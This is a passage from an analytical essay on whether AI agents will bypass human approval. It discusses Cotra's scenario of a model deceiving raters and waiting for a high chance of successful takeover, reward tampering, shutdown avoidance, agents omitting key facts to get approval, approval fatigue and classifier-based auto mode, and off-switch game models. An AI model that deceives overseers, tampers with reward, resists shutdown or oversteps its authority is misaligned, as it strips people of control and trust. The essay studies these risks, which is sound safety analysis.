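One reply is that many different goals are compatible with what an agent learned in training. Clark describes a 2023 paper in which Krakovna and Kramár consider only these goals and argue formally that an agent with one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In the payment example, an agent that wants the supplier paid and an agent that wants the books to show a payment could behave identically in every training task. If no task included an order to stop, the training scores also wouldn't show whether an agent would obey one. The result still assumes that the agent acquires a goal of this kind and plans to achieve it.

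Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One agent trained to open chests with keys was put in an environment with many keys, where it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to shrink as agents become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. Tarsney describes a more cautious position: if agents tend by default to seek power, it is hard to be very confident, before releasing one, that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will be, so the disagreement is partly about how much confidence people should demand before handing over high-stakes decisions.

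### Cotra's scenario

In 2022, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described in detail how ordinary training might produce an agent that seeks control. The scenario follows a fictional company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Cotra assumed that AI companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, that current training methods keep working until a model can do scientific research on its own, and that companies take only basic and obvious safety measures. Cotra wanted to work out what would happen without stronger precautions, but didn't claim that these assumptions were true and thought the exact scenario very unlikely.

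Alex goes through the usual stages of prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning. Its tasks range from mathematics and games to software and business advice, and its rewards come partly from people's ratings. This broad training teaches Alex to make inventive plans in unfamiliar situations, as the company intended.

Alex also reads about machine learning, helps write training software and receives thousands of human ratings. By the end, it knows that it is a model in training, what its raters look for and which mistakes they tend to make.

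In some tasks, this knowledge lets Alex earn more reward by misleading people. If a rater holds a false belief, agreeing with it may score better than correcting it. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game." Alex does what will score well, which usually means being helpful and honest but sometimes means deceiving the rater. Complete honesty could earn as much reward only if deception never scored better than honesty during training. Magma can hire better raters, set traps and penalize each lie it discovers, but Alex also learns from these measures which lies people can detect.

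Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. They work much faster than people and use their discoveries to build better computers and versions of themselves. Magma's staff can no longer follow individual decisions, so they judge the work by broad signs such as rising profits. Even though Alex hasn't yet tried to remove humans, they may already have left many important decisions to it.

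The best strategy changes once the copies could prevent humans from correcting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation earns Alex an average reward of 0.8. It can't always earn the maximum of 1, since training needs differences in reward to teach anything. An attempt to take control earns 1 if it succeeds, while failure brings a penalty of $c$. The attempt has the higher expected reward when its chance of success, $p$, satisfies

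$$p > \frac{0.8 + c}{1 + c}$$

Alex should wait until it has a 90 percent chance of success if the penalty is 1, and a 98 percent chance if the penalty is 9. No finite penalty raises the threshold to 100 percent. Cotra therefore argues that if Magma catches a failed attempt, punishing it is likely to select for patience. Alex would behave well in both periods until its chances were high enough, so a long record of good behavior couldn't rule this strategy out.

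Cotra argues that Alex might want to stop people from changing its goal or getting in its way even if training gave it some ambitious goal other than reward. It may have started out wanting to help people, but acting on that wish too openly would sometimes have reduced its reward, and many other motives would have produced the same behavior in training.

One objection is that few humans would seize power over others even if they could, because most have moral inhibitions. Cotra replies that Alex would be in an unusual position, because a group with different interests would control nearly everything about Alex's existence, and that people in that position might rebel without being psychopaths. This reply assumes that Alex's interests conflict with Magma's, and Thorstad would say that assumption still needs an argument.

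Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly stated goal by any means. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research, the model refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence against the older worry that an AI system would take a crude instruction literally, but it is weaker evidence against Cotra's scenario, in which Alex understands exactly what people want and would give the same answer.

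### An agent that intervenes in its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion, but its argument doesn't depend on raters making mistakes. It considers what an advanced agent would conclude about the source of its reward.

An article in The Conversation explains the argument with a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. From what the agent has seen so far, the reward could equal either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. A capable agent could easily test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would then match the paper, and the agent would learn that it should control what the camera sees.

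From then on, according to the article, the agent would try to make sure that the camera saw a 1 forever. More energy would always help it protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". People would threaten its reward because they might remove the paper or switch off the camera. By the same argument, if the accounts agent were rewarded for invoices marked as paid, it might alter the company's books and then have a reason to keep the auditor away.

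The argument works only if the agent plans far ahead, considers both explanations plausible, finds the experiment worth the risk and can overpower people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that consider only the near future, imitate people or avoid risks, but have concerns about all of them. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, are more hopeful. They describe ways to design an agent so that tampering with its reward would not help it achieve its goal.

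The argument also assumes that the agent acts to get reward. An accounts agent that had only a habit of paying matched invoices would have no reason to protect its score from an auditor. Researchers have begun to test whether trained models act to get reward.

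## The view that companies and users will remove humans from decisions themselves

Even if the agent did nothing wrong, the company could take the decision away from the finance manager by raising the approval limit to speed up payments. On this view, the people who deploy agents have most of the incentive to exclude humans, and they would still have it if training produced agents that asked a human whenever they should.

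### When review becomes the slow step

As the rest of the work speeds up, human review takes a larger share of the total time, so skipping it saves proportionally more. Suppose a task takes nine hours of work and one hour of review. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If an agent cuts the nine hours to half an hour, review takes two-thirds of the time, and a company that skips it can finish three times as many tasks.

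Something like this has happened at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the company's code, and The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes to review in the morning. Approving each step would have meant staying up all night.

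Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will make this convenience a necessity. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall well behind those that give AI systems substantial control, perhaps until the cautious companies can't compete at all. They also expect companies to stop training people for work that AI will probably take over, which would leave fewer people able to review that work later.

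Individuals face similar choices. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a hypothetical person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that giving business to such AI systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and cares about that. But one purchase adds very little to the problem, and other people will probably use the AI lawyer anyway, so the person chooses the cheaper option.

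Competition doesn't always reward the company that drops human review, though. If its agent pays fraudsters, a rival that still requires human approval will gain. The pressure to drop review is greatest where the losses come late or fall on other people, as in the AI lawyer example.

### Institutions that no longer depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They claim that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human work and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century.

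If AI systems replaced most of that work, both kinds of influence would weaken. People would have less money to spend, and strikes would have less effect. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The economy and government also affect each other, since a company could spend its gains from automation on lobbying for weaker rules. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave humans permanently unable to influence what happens to them, even if no AI system tried to seize power. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

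The argument depends heavily on whether institutions serve people because they need them. Retired people keep their votes and savings without working, which suggests that legal rights and property can protect people whose work isn't needed. But retired people live among workers whom companies and governments still need, and no society has tested whether those rights would last if workers were no longer needed. The share of income going to workers was steady over the period Kulveit and colleagues cite, so by this measure the process had not begun.

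Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might lose control while everything appeared to be going well. It argues that AI will make it much easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. A company that judged its AI accounts agent by the invoices it paid on time might see excellent figures for years while the agent made choices that the manager would have rejected. In Christiano's account, people notice some of these failures and improve their measures, but gradually lose the ability to keep up.

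In a 2021 essay on multipolar failure, which arises among many AI systems rather than from a single one, Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their own management. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Their boards see good results but no longer understand how the companies work. If one company held back, another would take its place. Critch therefore attributes the problem to competition rather than to any particular company or agent.

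On this view, obedient agents would help only partly. A company's owners could tell its agents to wait for approval, and the agents would obey, but the company would lose business to its rivals. To avoid this, the owners would need an agreement with those rivals or a law that bound all of them.

Even an agent that follows its user's wishes might reduce the user's control by changing those wishes. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated people receiving recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. The simulated people's values could change drastically even when the AI system's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These simple simulations show that such drift is possible, but not how large it would be among real people.

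### Approval fatigue

A person can also keep the formal right to approve an action while giving it little attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests become less attentive.

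Mitchell and colleagues argue that this fatigue could affect how agents are trained. An agent sends a long series of requests to its overseer, who gets tired and approves them quickly. If developers count the approvals as successes, training will favor whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer then finds it even harder to pay attention.

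In the payment example, a manager might approve a payment described as "Regular supplier, invoice matches order" in two seconds but spend ten minutes on a message that mentions the new bank account. If training rewarded quick approvals, the agent would learn to send the short message. It would omit the one fact the manager needed, without planning to deceive.

Their position paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment, and they call the feedback loop "potential". There is much better evidence for the human half of the loop than for the training half.

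Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A controlled study gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

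The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop supports the claim about fatigue, but most testers missed the danger before they had much time to get tired. Anthropic sells the automated alternative to these approvals, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

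The evidence that developers train agents on such approvals is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models on human feedback and evaluate deployed agents by measures such as task completion and user disapproval, but that doesn't show that anyone rewards an agent when a user clicks "approve". Training on users' reactions can also make agents involve users more, as when Composer learned to ask too many questions.

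No one has yet measured a link between people approving plans when tired and later agents producing plans that are easier to approve without careful review. The closest evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from chatbots. Users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and they gave favorable ratings to conversations in which their own beliefs or actions had become less realistic.

### Handing approval to another AI system

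Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having an AI system handle most approvals. In "auto mode", a second model, called a classifier, checks risky kinds of action before Claude Code takes them. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had blocked.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature that leaves final approval to a separate reviewer agent in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

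This may well prevent more accidents than careless human review. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so differences between the users or their projects could explain part of the gap.

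The classifier is weaker at recognizing what a person has authorized. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Reserving a decision for a person depends on correctly identifying who has agreed to what. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

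### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make people worse at overseeing it. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on. They then have to intervene only in the rare, difficult cases that the system can't handle, which require the most skill.

Suppose the finance manager used to handle every invoice and knew which suppliers had recently changed banks. After a year of approving the agent's correct payments, the manager no longer knows the suppliers and has little reason to expect a problem. The fraudulent invoice then arrives among hundreds of genuine ones. A better agent would make the fraud harder to catch, because the manager would have seen even fewer errors.

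Mitchell and colleagues find early signs of the same effect with AI agents. Experienced developers assume an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Developers also become less familiar with the code they have to review and find simple problems harder to fix. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research that links extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking, although some of it relies on self-reports.

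One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen. They suggest rotating overseers, planting errors to see whether people catch them, and having people record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. These measures bring back some of the work that companies bought the agent to avoid, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike them.

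Data from Claude Code give the objection some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

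That may be a sensible way to supervise programming, where people can undo many mistakes. It works less well for a bank transfer, because interrupting even one second after the payment is too late. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions, since people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections.

### How much people have delegated

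In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. The estimate measures who led the work, so it doesn't show what share of the important decisions Claude made.

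Staff had described a much smaller role for AI a year earlier. Most of the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic (2025) surveyed at the company said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. These were people's opinions about their own jobs, so the result isn't directly comparable with the later estimate.

Outside researchers have confirmed part of the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers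 can't check much of METR's reasoning.

During METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in improving AI. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. Under the competition argument, a company that would prefer a slower race but can't slow it alone would do this. A company might also delegate because it considers its supervision good enough, so this doesn't prove the argument.

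People seemed to remain more involved outside AI companies in early 2026. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But people were involved in 67 percent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't see any review outside the recorded exchange.

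Users have also removed approval steps themselves. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. About 62 percent of users had at some point used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Manual approval was still the default, so many people found the interruptions annoying enough to change it.

### Losses, liability and customers

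A company that loses money when its agent makes a mistake has a good reason to keep some approvals. Suppose a fraction $p$ of invoices are fraudulent, the manager catches a fraction $k$ of the fraudulent ones, and each review costs $c$. Reviewing an invoice is worthwhile when the amount at risk, $L$, satisfies

$$p \times k \times L > c \quad \text{or} \quad L > \frac{c}{p \times k}$$

If 0.5 percent of a company's invoices were fraudulent, and a manager could catch every fraud at a cost of $50 per review, the company would save money on average by reviewing every invoice above $10,000. These figures are invented, but they show why self-interest could lead companies to keep humans involved in large decisions while removing them from small ones.

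The threshold rises as people pay less attention. If the manager caught only 13.6 percent of frauds, like the testers in Anthropic's study, reviews would be worthwhile only above about $74,000. If an AI check came first and the manager caught only 6 more cases in 1,053, as the testers did, the threshold would be about $1.8 million, and the company would save money by letting the agent pay the $400,000 invoice without asking.

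A manager who phones the supplier would do much better than a tester who clicks through requests. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run individual commands. People apparently exercise judgment when they have a few substantial choices to review. Companies could therefore remove many small approvals and still keep people in charge of the important decisions, if the companies identify those decisions correctly.

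Liability makes companies bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall on customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability is less effective when a harm is spread over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to one decision. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has all three features.

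Many customers also want to stay in control. In a program described by Anthropic, a Stanford University team studied roughly 250,000 conversations or coding sessions with Claude from April and May 2026. In over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Yet the person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it unchanged. Business customers can also lock in a stricter setting for their staff or turn auto mode off, though they have to decide the extra control is worth the slower work.

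### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws could relieve the competitive pressure by requiring every company to keep people involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, but this requirement does not apply yet.

The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but the EU had by then postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published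 only one of the standards, on quality management.

Competition also influenced the debate about the law. Supporters of the amendments spoke of reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness, Raposo (2026) writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mostly postponed these demands without fixing them. If lawmakers come to share this view, they could weaken the oversight rules before companies have to follow them.

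Even in full force, Article 14 would leave many important decisions to the companies. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so company policy would still determine whether the finance manager has to approve its payments. Mitchell and colleagues also object that oversight rules like the Act's do little to address whether a real overseer could do what the rules require when faced with a rapid stream of actions.

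## The view that the incentive is weak or favors consulting humans

Laws that keep people involved would matter less if agents had their own reasons to consult people. Some researchers argue that an agent that isn't sure what its user wants will usually do better by asking. Other skeptics expect developers to train agents not to exceed their authority, since doing so drives customers away. They also point out that training doesn't reward an agent for anything it gains after an episode ends, and that organizations are slow to hand over consequential work.

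### Why an unsure agent should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the human, which may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows $U$.

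A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of $U$ and 0. A robot that decides alone has only its average estimate of $U$ to go on. It acts if the estimate is positive and otherwise switches itself off. The expected value of waiting, on the left, is at least as high as the expected value of deciding alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

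This holds because $\max(U, 0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of $U$ and at least 0. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the result with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range were −10 to 90, Rob would be 90 percent sure that Alice wanted the hotel. Asking would still be better, but only slightly, with an expected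 value of 40.5 compared with 40 for booking at once.

The robot benefits because the human's answer gives it information. A manager who blocked a tenth of payments regardless of their merits would only hinder an agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that kind of interruption to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good.

### When a question is worth its cost

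The basic game treats the human's attention as free. In the payment example, suppose that paying the invoice is worth +10 to the company if it wants the payment and −20 if it doesn't, and that asking the finance manager costs 1. The agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that the company wants the payment, and the manager knows for certain. The expected values are

$$\text{pay: } 10p - 20(1 - p) = 30p - 20 \qquad \text{stop: } 0 \qquad \text{ask: } 10p - 1$$

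When $p$ is above two-thirds, paying is better than stopping. Asking then prevents a loss of 20 whenever the payment is unwanted, so its expected gain is $20(1 - p)$, which exceeds its cost of 1 until $p$ reaches 0.95. When $p$ is below two-thirds, stopping is better than paying, and asking is better than stopping if $p$ is above 0.1.

| Chance that the company wants the payment | Pay at once | Stop | Ask | Best choice |
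|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Stop |
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 4 | Ask |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 7 | Ask |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | Pay or ask |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.9 | Pay |

Higher stakes strengthen the case for asking. If an unwanted payment costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, an agent that would otherwise pay should ask unless its confidence that the payment is wanted is at least $1 - c/L$. If a question costs 1, raising the loss from 20 to 2,000 raises this threshold from 95 to 99.95 percent. An agent that cared about the company's interests would therefore handle routine payments alone and bring the dangerous ones to the manager, which is roughly what most companies would want.

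But these payoffs are the company's, and the argument works only if the agent shares them. If the checker used in training never records fraud, the agent's reward doesn't include the −20. Training could add this loss by penalizing unwanted payments, or the agent might learn from other training to care what its user wants. Neth also raises the more basic concern that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected value.

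The calculation also gives the agent a reason to seek information, but no reason to respect the manager's authority. Under the company's rule, only the manager may approve payments above $50,000, however sure the agent is. At 99 percent confidence, the agent in the table would pay without asking, unless breaking the rule itself carried a penalty of more than 0.8.

### Overconfident agents and fallible managers

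An agent can be overconfident. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the company wants payments of a certain kind, when the true probability is 80 percent. It expects 9.7 from paying and 8.9 from asking, so it pays without asking. The company gets 4 on average, but would have gotten 7 if the agent had asked. The agent is also less likely to discover its mistake, because it has stopped asking.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error of this kind can make an agent ignore an order to stop. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an AI system learns a person's goals from what the person does. In Carey's example, a programming error gives the system a 10 percent chance of a wrong sign in its account of what the human values. The error does serious damage only for one of two equally likely sets of human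 preferences, so serious damage occurs in 5 percent of cases. The loss in those cases is 50, which averages to 2.5 across all cases, more than the system can make up in the others.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system assigns no probability to shutdown being better than continuing. Forcing it to obey the command raises the expected value to 0.9, but the system will avoid situations where people can give the command if it is able to. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tried making the system indifferent to shutdown, but this failed once avoiding the button brought even a trivial gain. Carey concludes that the mathematical results are no substitute for a shutdown button that works even when the rest of the system is faulty.

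Making agents very unsure of everything would be a simple way to prevent overconfidence, but it would also make them less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was less certain than its evidence warranted was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. An accounts agent that always put $p$ at 50 percent would ask about every invoice, even routine ones like the electricity bill.

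The incentive to consult humans is also weaker when humans make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In the payment example, suppose the agent correctly estimates a 90 percent chance that the payment is right, and the manager gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. Asking is then worth 6.9, slightly less than the 7 from paying at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

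Approval fatigue could therefore remove the agent's reason to ask. If a manager approved every genuine payment but caught only 13.6 percent of the bad ones, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, asking would never be the best choice at these payoffs. An agent unsure enough to need advice would do better not to pay the invoice.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how an agent should treat orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It proves that an agent that correctly models the person, and acts on what it infers the person wants, does at least as well as one that follows every order. Following every order therefore leaves people worse off when they err. Over time, the better agent comes to obey only the orders that serve the person's aims.

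In their simulations, an agent whose model omits something the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. For example, if the accounts agent's model of the manager covered due dates and amounts but not bank accounts, the agent couldn't make sense of the manager's refusal and might treat it as a mistake. Simulated agents whose models include irrelevant features are more obedient than they should be, but they still learn to do better than simple obedience.

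Milli and colleagues suggest having an agent follow all orders for a trial period while it checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the agent should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should eventually let agents judge which orders to follow, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. Carey replies that if the agent tests for only some kinds of error, humans still can't correct it when it has other kinds.

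### When the agent knows more than the person

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an agent can have good reason to act alone when each side knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

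| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person can't tell which code it has. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the agent asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which loses 1 at worst. That policy is worth 1.75, so the person is better off even though the agent leaves them out of half the decisions.

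Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent never needs to defer to a person if it knows everything the person knows. An accounts agent that had read every contract and email might know nearly all the facts the manager knows, though not what the manager would prefer. Giving the person more information, or the agent less, can even make the agent defer less often.

Garber and colleagues show that if the agent can tell the person everything it knows, the person can make the decision at no loss. But an agent that can send only limited messages sometimes defers less than one that can send none. A manager who skims a two-line request, for example, gets only a limited message.

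*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions that guarantee an agent of this kind shuts down when it should. They include two that few offices would always meet together: the agent knows what the person has observed, and the person never asks it to shut down when it would do better to continue.

Neth questions whether an agent would want the information. Designers may want a cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent can rationally refuse free information, because evidence is sometimes misleading. An agent can also have a reason not to ask if it doubts that it will draw the right conclusions from the answer.

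Competition between agents adds a reason not to defer that the original game leaves out. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents remain willing to defer when several of them interact. If each agent expects that another might act first, it stands to lose by waiting for a person, and agents that would each defer when alone may all stop deferring.

Despite these replies, the main result still holds for an agent that shares its user's aims, has realistic doubts, and can easily consult an attentive person. Developers can try to build such an agent, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that one will exist.

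### What developers lose when agents overstep

Companies that sell agents have good reason to build agents that consult people. A customer whose agent sent $400,000 to a fraudster would complain, cancel and possibly sue. Developers can respond, because they choose the rewards. When Composer began asking too many questions, its developers noticed and changed its reward, and they could do the same for an agent that asked too few.

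Clark describes a version of this argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If training rewards an agent for deferring and penalizes it for avoiding shutdown, the agent may become stably willing to accept correction. Clark grants that this would defeat the argument that agents have a general reason to weaken human vetoes, unless the willingness fails in situations unlike those in training.

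Visible failures also have consequences beyond a single customer. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) names a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of two events that let safety concerns take over public discussion of AI in September 2026. Such attention gives AI companies a reason to prevent another incident.

Deterring an agent need not be expensive. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow an idea from the economics of crime. In their model, training favors misbehavior when

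$$\text{gain from misbehaving} > \text{chance of an audit} \times \text{penalty}$$

The penalty is the difference between the reward for good behavior and the reward after an auditor finds a violation. In the earlier example of training on invoices, skipping the manager gained the agent 0.044 in reward. To remove this advantage with a penalty of 1, developers would need to audit only about 4.4 percent of attempts. With a penalty of 10, they would need to audit fewer than one in 200.

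But when auditing deters violations, auditors have less reason to continue. Suppose an auditor gains 100 from catching a violation, loses 1 on each audit, and loses nothing from false alarms. Auditing stops being worthwhile once fewer than 1 percent of attempts contain a violation. Auditors then check less, which makes misbehavior worthwhile again, so in this model an agent that gains from misbehaving won't keep behaving well without audits.

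Agarwal and colleagues trained two small language models together, one to write code and the other to check it, and kept adjusting the rewards during training. Their method cut coding hallucinations by 52 percent compared with their best alternative. When they trained the code-writing model alone, it refused nearly every problem, a failure their method avoided. The experiment supports the idea that developers can train against a fault they can recognize, although it concerned incorrect code and not decisions that belonged to someone else.

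Some harms are too rare for developers to see in testing. If an agent wrongly bypassed its user in one of every 10,000 tasks, a developer would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no example in 1,000 test tasks. Customers who gave the agent a million tasks a day would encounter about 100 a day. If customers notice and report a harm, its rarity mostly delays the correction until after release. That delay may be acceptable for a misplaced file but not for a large bank transfer.

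Harm that appears late is harder to train against. If the supplier calls six weeks after the payment, someone has to trace the loss back to a question the agent never asked, and the developer may have trained another model on the same flawed tasks by then. Other harm may never be discovered. An agent that got the manager's approval by leaving out the change of bank account would have a clean record, and the manager might appreciate its short messages. Since no audit would catch the omission, even an enormous penalty wouldn't deter it.

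Developers also hear mainly from the people who pay them. If a customer's agent books a delivery slot without asking, the customer may be pleased with the speed, but the warehouse worker who has to stay late as a result isn't the developer's customer. The argument from self-interest is therefore strongest for overstepping that quickly upsets a paying user, and weakest for the gradual or widespread harms that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

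### Why lasting control earns no reward

Standard RL gives an agent credit only for what happens within an episode. If the accounts agent secured permanent access to the payment system during a training task, the access would earn it no further reward after the task ended. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce seeking control for later use. An agent that used turns to seek such control would often score lower than one that only processed the invoice.

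Suppose switching off the approval screen takes the agent five turns and saves one turn on every invoice afterward. If an episode contains only one invoice, the agent loses four turns. Training will discourage the agent from switching off the screen if using more turns lowers its score. The takeover in Cotra's scenario needs a much longer horizon than a one-invoice episode.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues partly support the argument, since ordinary learning algorithms generally did not use the shortcut. The outer loop could make its use common because copying the best performers rewarded gains that lasted longer than a single learning step. Developers who choose between versions of an agent based on results over weeks of use might unintentionally create a similar pressure.

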